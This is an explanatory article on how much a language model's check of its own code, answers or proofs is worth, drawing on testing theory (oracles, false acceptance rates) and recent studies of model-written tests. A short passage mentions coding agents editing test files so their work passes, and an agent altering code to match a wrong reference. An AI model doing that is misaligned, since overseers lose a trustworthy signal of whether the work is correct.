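# When can a model trustworthily check its own outputs?

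## What a self-check is and what a pass is worth

A self-check is any check of an output by the model that produced it. People increasingly use self-checks on the programs, answers and mathematical proofs that large language models write. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors is quick. However, a model that misunderstood a task while writing the answer may misunderstand it in the same way while checking. Software engineers had this problem with human programmers long before language models, and the theory of software testing that developed around it provides most of the concepts for analysing self-checks by models.

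### Forms of self-check

In programming, the usual self-check is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and uses an assertion, a line of code that reports an error if the result differs from the expected one. Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands in a loop, vary widely in how often they write tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined recorded runs of six models on 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 83.6% and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%. The files contained more statements that print a value than assertions. Printing a value doesn't check it, so much of this testing consists of the model looking at a value and deciding whether it seems right.

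Vendors build their products around the loop of writing, running and fixing code. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, the May 2025 announcement of a coding agent, described a model that had been rewarded in training on real coding tasks and could run tests repeatedly until they passed. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users of its agent Claude Code to supply anything that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test suite, a build, or a screenshot to compare with a design. Some of these are self-checks, such as tests the agent has just written, but a test suite that engineers wrote last year comes from outside the model. An outside test can also lose its independence if the agent edits it, which is why Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends blocking the agent from editing test files while it fixes a bug.

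A model can also reread its answer and give a verdict. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. In one, the model judges its reasoning with the full response in view, and the paper reports that 70–87% of these verdicts were correct. In the other, the model writes questions about the facts and calculations behind the response, answers each without seeing the response, and then compares its answers with the response. Some models reread without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Anthropic's guide suggests a final review in a new session, where the model sees the change under review but not the rest of its earlier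 work or its reasoning.

Sampling again requires no verdict from the model. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can yield a different answer each time it is asked. A script collects several answers and takes the most frequent one, or treats disagreement as a warning. If the answers are programs, the script runs them on the same inputs and compares their outputs.

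Finally, a model can write a proof along with its answer, in a formal language such as Lean. A separate program that contains no language model then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones, so the verdict on the steps doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the model often still writes the formal statement to be proved, and a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes.

### Who relies on them

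Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. Most respondents (82%) said human developers read all or most AI-written code before it is merged into the main codebase, but this reading is often not thorough. While 58% said they understand the intent of a change without every detail, 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. If an agent wrote those tests, the human's approval depends on the agent's check of its own work.

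Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers for 2026 and found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before committing it. Sonar sells code-checking tools, and CodeRabbit, which sponsored the LeadDev survey, sells AI code review, so both companies stand to gain from concern about AI-generated code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and one pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

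### Two ways for a check to be wrong

The worth of a pass in any of these settings depends on two numbers, which require some definitions. A specification describes what an output must satisfy, in ordinary or formal language. An output is whatever the model delivers, such as a function, an answer or a proof. It is right if it satisfies the specification and wrong otherwise. A check is a procedure that takes the task and the output and returns pass or fail.

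The false acceptance rate is the probability that the check passes a wrong output, P(pass | wrong). The false rejection rate is the probability that it fails a right output, P(fail | right). Papers on language models usually call them the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

A check's overall accuracy doesn't show its false acceptance rate or its false rejection rate. If 80% of a model's outputs are right, a check that passes every output without examining it is correct 80% of the time, but its false acceptance rate is 100%.

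### Bayes' rule for a passed check

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an output is right once it has passed. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1:

odds(right, after a pass) = odds(right, before) × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

The check contributes only the fraction on the right. Its numerator is one minus the false rejection rate, and its denominator is the false acceptance rate.

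Suppose a model's outputs are right 80% of the time, so the odds that an output is right are 4 to 1, and a check passes 95% of right outputs. If the check also passes 60% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. That raises them to about 6.3 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If the check passes only 10% of wrong outputs, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, which raises them to 38 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Counting outputs gives the same results. Out of 1,000 outputs, 800 are right, and 760 of those pass. Of the 200 wrong ones, 120 pass in the first case and 20 in the second, so 760 of 880 passing outputs are right in the first case and 760 of 780 in the second.

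| False acceptance rate | Confidence after a pass, from 80% | Confidence after a pass, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 86% | 61% |
| 10% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 99% |

In the top row, the check passes right and wrong outputs equally often, so a pass gives no information about whether an output is right, however thorough the check may look. The last column covers harder tasks, where a pass from the same check leaves more doubt.

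The false rejection rate has little effect on the confidence that a passed output is right. If the 60% check passed every right output, that confidence would rise only from 86% to 87%. The rate matters for the outputs that fail. The 60% check rejects 40 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, so one in three rejected outputs is right, and an agent that tries to fix it may break working code.

Lu and colleagues call this quantity precision, the share of passed outputs that are right. They define "verifier gain" as precision minus the model's accuracy without the check. The gain is about 6 percentage points for the 60% check and 17 for the 10% check.

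Repeating a check helps less than it seems to. A second pass multiplies the odds again, but the fraction now uses the probabilities for outputs that have already passed once. If the second run of the 60% check were independent of the first, two passes would bring the confidence to about 91%. If the second run passes exactly the outputs that the first passed, the fraction is 1 and the confidence stays at 86%. Likewise, we can't tell much about how much confidence fifty rounds of review add from their number alone.

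### The rate on the model's own errors

A false acceptance rate depends on which wrong outputs the checker is tested on. For a self-check, the relevant ones are the model's own errors, and several experiments indicate that a model judges these differently from other errors.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Six open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged their answers in a fresh context. On average, they passed 71.0% of their wrong answers. The false acceptance rate exceeded the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Even if a model passed 95% of its right answers, with a false acceptance rate of 71% a pass would raise confidence in an answer from 80% to only about 84%.

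Jin and colleagues then gave every model the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written which. After they adjusted for how lenient each model was and how hard its errors were to catch, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of comparable errors by others would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. These were small models on a task poorly suited to self-checking, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general-domain image benchmarks, so the 71% should not be applied to code or to larger models. The difference between how often models accept their own errors and those of others is the more useful finding.

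A similar effect appears in text. Lu and colleagues tested 21 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. They found that models better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own model family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the larger commercial models of its time, detected errors least well in its own responses. This may be partly because strong models make subtle mistakes. All three models in that comparison spotted errors more easily in the responses of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.

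*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points to plausibility as the cause. The model in that experiment strongly tended to endorse its own answers, but it did not endorse every answer it saw. When shown wrong answers it had not produced, it changed its answer on 75% of trials if the wrong answer was hard to dismiss, 93% if it was easy to dismiss, and 99% if it was unrelated to the question. A model's own errors are almost inevitably ones it finds plausible, so testing a self-check with obvious planted mistakes will overestimate how well it catches the model's own.

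### The circle example

For example, suppose the specification is for a function that takes three points in the plane and returns the radius of the smallest circle containing them all.

The smallest circle that contains the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) has radius 5. No smaller circle can contain the first two points, because they are 10 apart. The circle of radius 5 centred at (5,0) contains both, as well as the third point, which is 1 from the centre. A programmer who remembers that three points determine a circle may instead compute the circle *through* all three, which has centre (5,−12) and radius 13. This circle also contains the points, but it is far larger than necessary.

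The fault is easy to miss because the two circles are the same unless one of the triangle's angles exceeds 90°. (Three points on a line have no circle through them and need separate treatment.) *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that coding agents made this mistake.

Suppose a model has confused the two circles and now writes a test for its function. The test needs an expected result, and the source of that result is called an oracle in testing theory. Here the model derives the expected result from the same confusion, so it works out 13, the function returns 13, and the test passes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, observed wrong code and wrong tests agreeing in this way. A test on the points (0,0), (6,0) and (0,8) passes for a different reason. Its expected result, 5, is correct, and the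 faulty function also returns 5 because the two circles are the same for a right triangle.

The other forms of self-check can fail in the same way. On rereading, the model may find that the code matches its own mistaken idea of the task. A second sample may contain the same formula. A formal proof may correctly establish that the centre is equally far from all three points, even though the specification asked for something else. A second reading or a second sample may also find the right circle. When it does not, the result is a shared blind spot, which is an error that the author makes and the check misses for the same reason.

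When a check shares the blind spots of the model that wrote it, a pass is worth less than a test on planted slips would suggest. Suppose that of the 200 wrong outputs in the earlier count, 160 contain slips such as a mistyped sign and 40 contain misunderstandings like the one about the circle. Suppose also that the check passes 5% of the slips and 95% of the misunderstandings. Then 8 slips and 38 misunderstandings get through, the false acceptance rate is 23%, and about 94% of the outputs that pass are correct. Someone who had measured the check only on planted slips would have estimated a false acceptance rate of 5% and concluded that almost 99% of the outputs that pass are correct. Adding more tests for slips would hardly help, because they could catch at most 8 of the 46 errors that get through. To make a pass worth more, one has to know which features of a check lower its false acceptance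 rate on the errors its own author makes.

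## How a test knows the right answer

Running the faulty circle function on the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) takes a fraction of a second and returns 13. The run doesn't show that the correct answer is 5. Whoever writes a test for the function has to get the 5 from somewhere else, and for many programs, finding the correct output is much harder than running the program. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

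### Programs that nobody can test

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle needs a source of expected results and a way to compare them with the program's output, and either can go wrong. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) includes both in its definition.

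Early research on testing mostly assumed that an oracle existed and studied which inputs to choose. Elaine Weyuker challenged that assumption in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if finding the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer nobody knew. Others produce more output than anyone can examine. Weyuker also included cases where the tester misunderstands the problem and so checks the output against the wrong specification.

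The circle function is easy to test by Weyuker's main conditions, since a person can work out the smallest circle around three points by hand. A model that has confused the two circles is like Weyuker's mistaken tester, because its expected result is for a different problem. When a model writes a simulation or a new calculation, there may also be no known answer to check against.

Patel and Hierons reviewed 137 papers on testing without an ordinary oracle and found five families of techniques. Testers compare the program with a separately written version, check relations between its outputs, insert assertions, train a machine-learning model to predict the output, or apply statistical tests. Each technique replaces the missing expected result with another source of information, which may also be wrong.

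### The formal definition

Barr and colleagues describe a test as a sequence of stimuli, such as inputs and settings, and observations of the program's responses. An oracle D is a function that returns true or false for such a sequence. It is a partial function, so it may return no verdict for some sequences. In the circle example, one sequence is "call the function on these three points, observe 13", and a good oracle returns false for it.

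To say how good an oracle is, Barr and colleagues compare it with a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always returns the right verdict. For a test sequence *a*:

- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so it accepts only right behaviour.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so it accepts all right behaviour.

For the behaviour observed in a test, a sound oracle has a false acceptance rate of zero and a complete oracle has a false rejection rate of zero. Neither property is worth much alone, because an oracle can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

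Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, use the same two definitions and note that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because they usually check only part of what a program does. Oracles can also be too strict. In one of their examples, an oracle that accepts only 1⅓ rejects 1.3334, although the application doesn't need more precision. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle as a tool that helps a tester decide whether the program passed, and treats its verdicts as fallible.

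Staats and colleagues also distinguish a program that is correct on one test from one that is correct altogether. The faulty circle function is correct on the right triangle (0,0), (6,0) and (0,8), so even a perfect oracle accepts it there. On (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), it passes only if the oracle's expected answer is 13, which is wrong. Adding inputs helps when the existing ones miss the fault, but does little when the oracle has the same error as the function.

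Some oracles, such as a language model asked to judge an answer, can give different verdicts on different runs. Barr and colleagues call such an oracle probabilistically sound if any behaviour it accepts more than half the time, by some fixed margin, is right. It is probabilistically complete if it accepts every right behaviour more than half the time, again by a fixed margin. If both conditions hold, a tester can become as confident as they like in the majority verdict by repeating the judgement. However, the conditions have to hold for each behaviour separately. If a model confuses the two circles and accepts the answer 13 in 90% of its reviews, repeating the review makes a wrong majority more likely.

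### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle each covered. Of these, 317 were on specified oracles, 245 on derived oracles and 76 on implicit oracles. The remaining 56 covered cases with no automated oracle, where a person usually makes the judgement.

A **specified oracle** compares the program's behaviour with a formal specification. For the circle, the full specification is that *r* is the smallest radius for which some centre lies within *r* of all three points. A partial specification is quicker to check. If *d* is the largest distance between any two of the points, the radius must be at least *d*/2 and, by Jung's theorem, at most *d*/√3. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), *d* is 10, so the radius must lie between 5 and about 5.77, and 13 fails. These bounds are complete because they never reject a correct radius,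 but they are not sound, because they would accept 5.5. They also accept the circle through all three points whenever the triangle's largest angle is at most 120°.

Programmers often write such conditions into the code as assertions. Barr and colleagues credit Alan Turing with the idea that a developer should write the assertions and a separate tester should check them. In a self-check, the same model does both.

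A **derived oracle** takes its information from something other than a specification, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a second program. For the circle, a tester could write a slow program that tries every centre on a fine grid, measures the distance from each centre to the point farthest from it, and returns the smallest of these distances. This program gets 5 for the flat triangle without using the formula for a circle through three points. Davis and Weyuker called such a separately written program a pseudo-oracle. Metamorphic relations, properties that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, are also derived oracles.

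An **implicit oracle** checks for behaviour that is nearly always wrong, such as a crash or a memory leak. It needs no specification or knowledge of the subject. For example, the usual formula for the circle through three points divides by the area of the triangle. If the points lie on a line, the area is zero and a Python program stops with an error, which shows the fault even to someone who knows no geometry. On the flat triangle, however, the function runs normally and returns 13, so an implicit oracle detects no error.

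Finally, a **human oracle** is a person who judges the result. Someone who draws the three points and a circle of radius 13 will probably see that the circle is far too big. But people are slow and make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misclassified half of the incorrect properties listed by Daikon, a tool that runs a program many times and reports properties that held in every run. If Daikon ran on the faulty circle function, it might list the property that the centre is equally far from all three points. A person could easily approve this, and a test built on it would then reject a correct function.

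### Where a model gets its expected results

These categories describe the form of an oracle. Judging a self-check also requires knowing where the oracle's information comes from, because a model can build the same form of oracle from very different sources.

A test's expected answer often comes from the model's reading of the request, as when the model that had confused the two circles worked out 13 for its test. A formal specification that the model writes depends on the same reading, though its notation may make it look more authoritative.

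A model can also take the expected result from its own code. For example, it runs the function, gets 13 and copies that number into a test. Regression tests work this way. They assume the existing version is right, and they are useful for detecting later changes. But such a test can't show whether a new function is correct, because unless the function's output varies between runs, the test will pass at first even if 13 is wrong.

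The information in a crash comes from the language's interpreter or the operating system. The information in an outside reference, such as an example from the user or an established geometry library, comes from whoever produced the reference. A person who works out the radius before seeing the model's answer also brings outside information. If they read the model's explanation first, they may adopt its interpretation of the task, so their verdict would depend partly on the model.

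### Why the source matters

A test adds assurance only to the extent that its oracle, the means it uses to judge whether an output is correct, contains information that the output did not already depend on.

1. A pass raises confidence only if right outputs pass more often than wrong ones. This is Bayes' rule, and nobody disputes it.
2. On an input that exposes an error, a wrong output passes only if the oracle accepts the wrong result. When the result is a number, two unrelated mistakes rarely lead to the same one, but the same mistake made twice usually does. (When the only possible results are yes and no, unrelated mistakes also agree.)
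3. If the expected result depends only on things that the output also depended on, an error in any of those things changes both in the same way. They still agree, and the test passes about as often as it would without the error.

Together, the premises imply that a pass says almost nothing about errors in whatever the output and the oracle have in common.

A test can catch a typing mistake even when the model wrote both the test and the code from the same understanding of the task. The model works out the expected result separately, so the mistyped line affects the function's output but not the expected result. Running the code also reveals the actual output, which the model could only predict while writing. The same test can miss a misunderstanding of the task, because the misunderstanding can affect both the code and the expected result.

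The third premise, that an error in the model's understanding will reappear when it writes the test, is more open to dispute. Models are partly random, so the model may interpret the request correctly the second time. The expected result then doesn't depend on the earlier error, and the test can catch it. How often errors reappear has to be measured and may differ between models and tasks.

A test can catch an error if the model would still have written the same expected result after making it, but not if the error would have changed the expected result along with the output. One can check this for each possible error.

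In the earlier count of 1,000 outputs, 38 of the 40 misunderstandings passed, and about 94% of the outputs that passed were right. If an outside oracle catches 80% of the misunderstandings and the check still passes 5% of the slips, 8 of each get through, and about 98% of the outputs that pass are right.

### A crash detector, a textbook and a calculator

An oracle can be independent in the relevant way even if the same model wrote both the code and the test. Suppose the model that wrote the circle function also writes a script that calls it on thousands of random triples of points and reports any crash. The script can still add information because the crashes come from the interpreter, which stops at a division by zero even if the model didn't account for that case when writing the function.

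The model's choices still limit what the script can find. If the model picks random decimal coordinates, three points almost never fall exactly on a line, so the crash is unlikely to appear. If it picks three different points from a 4-by-4 grid of whole numbers, about one triple in thirteen lies on a line. If the model wrote the function to catch its own errors and return zero, the script would report nothing. With any of these inputs, the script would accept 13 for the flat triangle.

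Other people worked out and checked the values in textbooks, but a remembered value reaches the test through the model's memory. If the model recalled the same formula when it wrote the code, recalling it again adds little evidence that the code is correct. The model may also recall a value that is correct for a different question, for example by using the formula for the circle through three points.

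Evidence from physics suggests that capable models sometimes use a correct result where it doesn't apply. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that stronger models usually apply the right physics but sometimes substitute a familiar textbook result for the one the question requires. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem on which GPT-5.6-Sol, in three of four attempts, took an extra minus sign from a paper. The paper was correct, but it was about a related quantity, so the sign did not apply.

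Looking up a value protects against misremembering it, but the model still has to decide whether it fits the problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with and without web search. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 with web search used starting data from a relevant paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make this error without web search. On a four-dimensional problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used another paper's formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime without adapting them.

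A calculator is very reliable, but only for the calculation it receives. The flat triangle has sides of √26, √26 and 10, and an area of 5. To find the radius of the circle through its three points, a model multiplies the sides and divides by four times the area, and the calculator correctly gives 13. If the model had done this arithmetic without the calculator while writing its answer, the calculator could catch a slip. It can't catch the choice of the wrong circle, because the model made that choice before entering any numbers.

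### When the reference answer is wrong

An outside oracle can be independent of the model and still be wrong. In the experiment by Chandra and colleagues, specialists supplied each problem with a solution, and the answers were numbers that would be very hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every one of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

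As models improve, an answer that a test rejects is more likely to be right, with the error in the test's reference answer. Suppose a check rejects every wrong answer, and rejects a right answer exactly when the reference is wrong. If the model's accuracy is *a* and a fraction *e* of the references are wrong, independently of whether the model is right, then the share of rejected answers that are right is *ae* / (*ae* + 1 − *a*), which increases with *a*.

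| Model's accuracy | 2% of references wrong | 5% of references wrong | 10% of references wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 90% | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| 98% | 49% | 71% | 83% |

A few wrong reference answers hardly matter when the model being tested is weak, because almost every rejection is due to a real error, but they can cause most of the rejections when the model is right 98% of the time.

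Ansari and colleagues found this pattern on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks and attributed only 19 to the models. In 194 cases the benchmark was at fault, because the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption. One question about the energy of a magnetic system, for example, allowed two conventions whose answers differ by a factor of four. The other 95 cases were grading errors. In one, the automatic grader gave a model no credit for giving the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), although this equals the correct reference answer, √6P/18.

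Checking a reference answer against a second program doesn't catch every error, because two programs can implement the same specification faithfully and agree on an answer that the specification's source does not support. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, computed its reference answers with code and checked them against a second implementation of the same specification. The benchmark marked nine answers from the four best models wrong, but only five of these contained model errors. In the other four answers, the models had followed a published report on radiation shielding where the benchmark's questions departed from it or left a factor unspecified.

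A disagreement between an answer and its reference doesn't show whether the answer, the reference or both are wrong, or whether the question is unclear. Chandra and colleagues needed the specialists to determine which it was. An agent that changed its code until its answer matched the reference would have replaced correct answers with incorrect ones when the reference was wrong.

Answers that match the reference get less scrutiny than answers that don't. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so they could not have found a wrong reference there that the model's answer matched. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of their specialists used AI tools to help solve the problems. If a tool led a specialist into an error that the tested model also makes, the model's wrong answer would match the reference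 and nobody would have a reason to recheck it.

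## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A model that confused the two circles in its code may or may not repeat the mistake when it works out the expected result for a test. Konstantinou and colleagues measured how often a model's tests expose faults in model-written code, and whether that changes when the model can see the code while it writes the tests.

### Tests written with the code in view

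The tasks came from three public benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP contain short Python exercises, and BigCodeBench has harder tasks that use outside libraries. Each task has a description, a reference solution and a set of tests. Five models wrote ten solutions to every task, and the researchers kept the solutions that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one benchmark test. They dropped any that failed more than half of the tests, then chose the solution to each task that failed the fewest, so the study used faults that few inputs expose.

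Each model then wrote tests in a fresh context, given the task description, the faulty code, or both. To reproduce an ordinary coding session, the researchers also inserted the faulty code as the model's answer to the task and asked for tests in the same conversation. The model could repair tests that didn't compile, but it did not revise tests that failed. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution.

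Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code, in the same conversation, detected about 14%. Every model's tests detected fewer faults once the model had seen the code. The table gives the drop from the description-only tests in percentage points.

| Model | Description and code | Same conversation | Code, with chain-of-thought | Code, with verification questions |
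|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

The last two columns show results for prompts meant to make the model more careful. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. The verification prompt asks the model questions about its first draft to help it find and correct mistakes. Neither prompt brought detection back to the level reached with the description alone, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with chain-of-thought than without it.

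When a model could already see the code, adding the task description raised fault detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. The researchers also tried deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions of the MBPP tasks. Tests written from these still had a detection rate 11 to 14 points higher than tests written from the full description together with the code.

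The loss was about as large in a fresh context as in the original conversation. This suggests that the harm comes from having the code in context, whether or not the conversation that produced it is there too. Pasting the code into a new session therefore probably doesn't make the tests much more independent.

### Reaching a fault and recognising it

A test can miss a fault because its input doesn't expose the fault or because its expected result is wrong. To separate these cases, Konstantinou and colleagues check whether the test triggers the fault, meaning that the faulty code and the reference solution give different outputs on the test's input. In the circle example, a test on a right triangle doesn't trigger the fault. A test on the flat triangle with corners (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) does, but it detects the fault only if its expected result is 5.

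Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Models that saw the code apparently chose inputs that reached the fault at least as often, but then wrote down the wrong expected result. This is an inference, since the researchers did not examine the assertions directly, but the other explanations they considered fit less well. Line coverage was similar across the conditions, and writing more tests didn't help. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the verification prompt and 4,374 from the description alone, and the smaller set detected more faults.

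Earlier studies had found a similar effect. In *Rethinking the Influence of Source Code on Test Case Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eleven models a task description with either correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval, 80% of the tests were right when the models were given correct code, compared with 57% when the code was incorrect. On APPS, a harder benchmark, fault detection fell from 40% to 20%. Models were also less easily misled by their own code, which is another reason to doubt that authorship is the main cause.

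Stronger reasoning may make a model follow the code more closely. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code accepted the faulty behaviour, and 2.98% exposed it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tended to write more tests that accepted faulty behaviour when the code was faulty, and more useful tests when it was correct.

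Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Do LLMs generate test oracles that capture the actual or the expected program behaviour?*, showed GPT-3.5 an assertion and some Java code and asked whether the assertion was correct. The model approved 41–46% of correct assertions when the code was correct, and 32–37% when the code contained a fault. The researchers concluded that the model judged assertions by what the code did. However, the model also rejected more wrong assertions when the code was faulty (80–84%, compared with 51–62%), so part of the drop in approvals may come from a general tendency to answer "incorrect" when shown faulty code.

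In the same study, GPT-3.5 judged assertions better when the tests kept their developers' names for tests and variables. With one prompt, its accuracy fell from 44% to 28% when the researchers replaced those names with meaningless ones. A name such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath" shows what a developer intended, independently of what the code does. When a model writes both the code and the tests, it also chooses the names, so they add no outside information.

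### What a pass was worth

The detection rates show how much a developer could have learned from a pass. Suppose half of a model's programs are right and right programs always pass. Tests that detect 25% of the wrong programs let through 75 wrong ones for every 100 right ones, so a pass raises the probability that a program is right from 50% to about 57%. Tests written after the code let through 86 wrong ones, so a pass raises it to about 54%.

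Correct programs sometimes fail model-written tests because the tests often have wrong expected results. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis had models write tests for six open-source Java projects, and almost 43% of the tests did not pass. A wrong expected result can also make a faulty program fail even when the tests miss its actual fault. Wrong expected results therefore make passes rarer for both correct and faulty programs, which gives little reason to think that a pass is stronger evidence of correctness than the simple calculation suggests.

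The choice of faults matters more, because the researchers left out programs that crashed or failed most of the benchmark's tests, and real code contains many such faults. If half of a model's wrong programs had faults so obvious that its tests always caught them, the false acceptance rates would fall to 37.5% and 43%, and a pass would raise confidence that a program is correct to about 73% or 70%. The comparison between the conditions is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the models faced the same kind of deliberately hard faults in each.

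The models were also mostly small. Four of the five were cheaper alternatives to their developers' larger models, and the fifth, Llama 3.3, was an older open-weight model.

### Results from stronger models

Larger models are better at exposing faults when asked to look for one. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) collected 173 faulty programs that models had written for competitive programming problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. They gave twelve models, including the leading ones of early 2026, a problem and a faulty program, and asked for a test consisting of one input and its expected output. The test succeeded if the faulty program failed it and a correct human solution passed it.

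When the models were told that the program was faulty, they succeeded 61% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite managed 26%. In a second version of the task, the model first had to decide whether the program was faulty, and wrote a test only if it decided that it was. This version is more relevant to self-checking, because a model that checks its own work isn't told whether there is a fault. The average fell to 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 75% of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, a pass would raise confidence that the program is correct from 50% to 67% for the average model and to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6.

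These figures may overstate how well the models test programs. Every program in the set was faulty, so suspecting every program carried no penalty, and the experiment can't show how many correct programs the models would have rejected. The faulty programs also came from a range of models, so most of the tests were not self-checks. A model that was good at writing programs was not necessarily good at testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems, more than any other model, but exposed only 48% of the faults when it had to decide for itself whether a program was faulty.

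The models had the most difficulty finding the right input. When they knew there was a fault, 86% of their inputs were valid, but only 64% made the faulty program and the correct one disagree. Once they had found such an input, the expected output was right 96% of the time. Konstantinou and colleagues had found signs of the opposite problem. The different instructions probably explain part of the difference. A model looking for a fault needs an input on which the program departs from the problem statement, so it has to work out the right output before choosing the input. For example, a model that picks a flat triangle because the circle through the three points is too big already knows that 13 is wrong, whereas a model writing tests for the code may pick the same triangle for variety and take 13 from the formula.

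Bansal and colleagues did not try the task without showing these stronger models the code, so we can't tell from their results whether seeing it helped or hurt.

### Expected results from another source

If models take wrong expected results from the code, one remedy is to withhold the code. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this on ten real faults in a Java library. For each fault, they compared the code before and after the repair and described the correct behaviour in ordinary language. Five models each received this requirement without the code and wrote a small program to compute the expected results. Ma and Eisty also wrote a reference program from the same requirement. The programs by DeepSeek-V3, the best model, agreed with the reference on 89% of test cases, and those by Mistral-7B, the weakest, agreed on 66%.

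Four of the five models agreed more with the requirement than with the library's actual behaviour, though only by two to three percentage points. The models had trouble with rules that need careful counting, such as choosing a number type from the number of digits, but all five were right on every case for a calendar rule. Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements after seeing the repair, so each one described the behaviour that the faulty code had got wrong, which a user's request rarely does.

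A clear requirement doesn't ensure correct tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined tests by five models on four benchmarks. In one setting, the models received inputs that trigger the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, but their test suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults. This seems to conflict with the 96% in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where models usually got the expected output right once they had found a revealing input. But those models had chosen the inputs themselves, so the inputs were probably cases they understood.

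When there is no separate description of what the code should do, the code itself may be the best available evidence of what its developer wanted. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took 36 real Java faults and the tests that exposed them, removed the assertions, and asked two older models to write new ones. When the models saw only the rest of the test, 41% of their attempts exposed the fault and passed on the repaired code. When they also saw the whole faulty class, 54% did.

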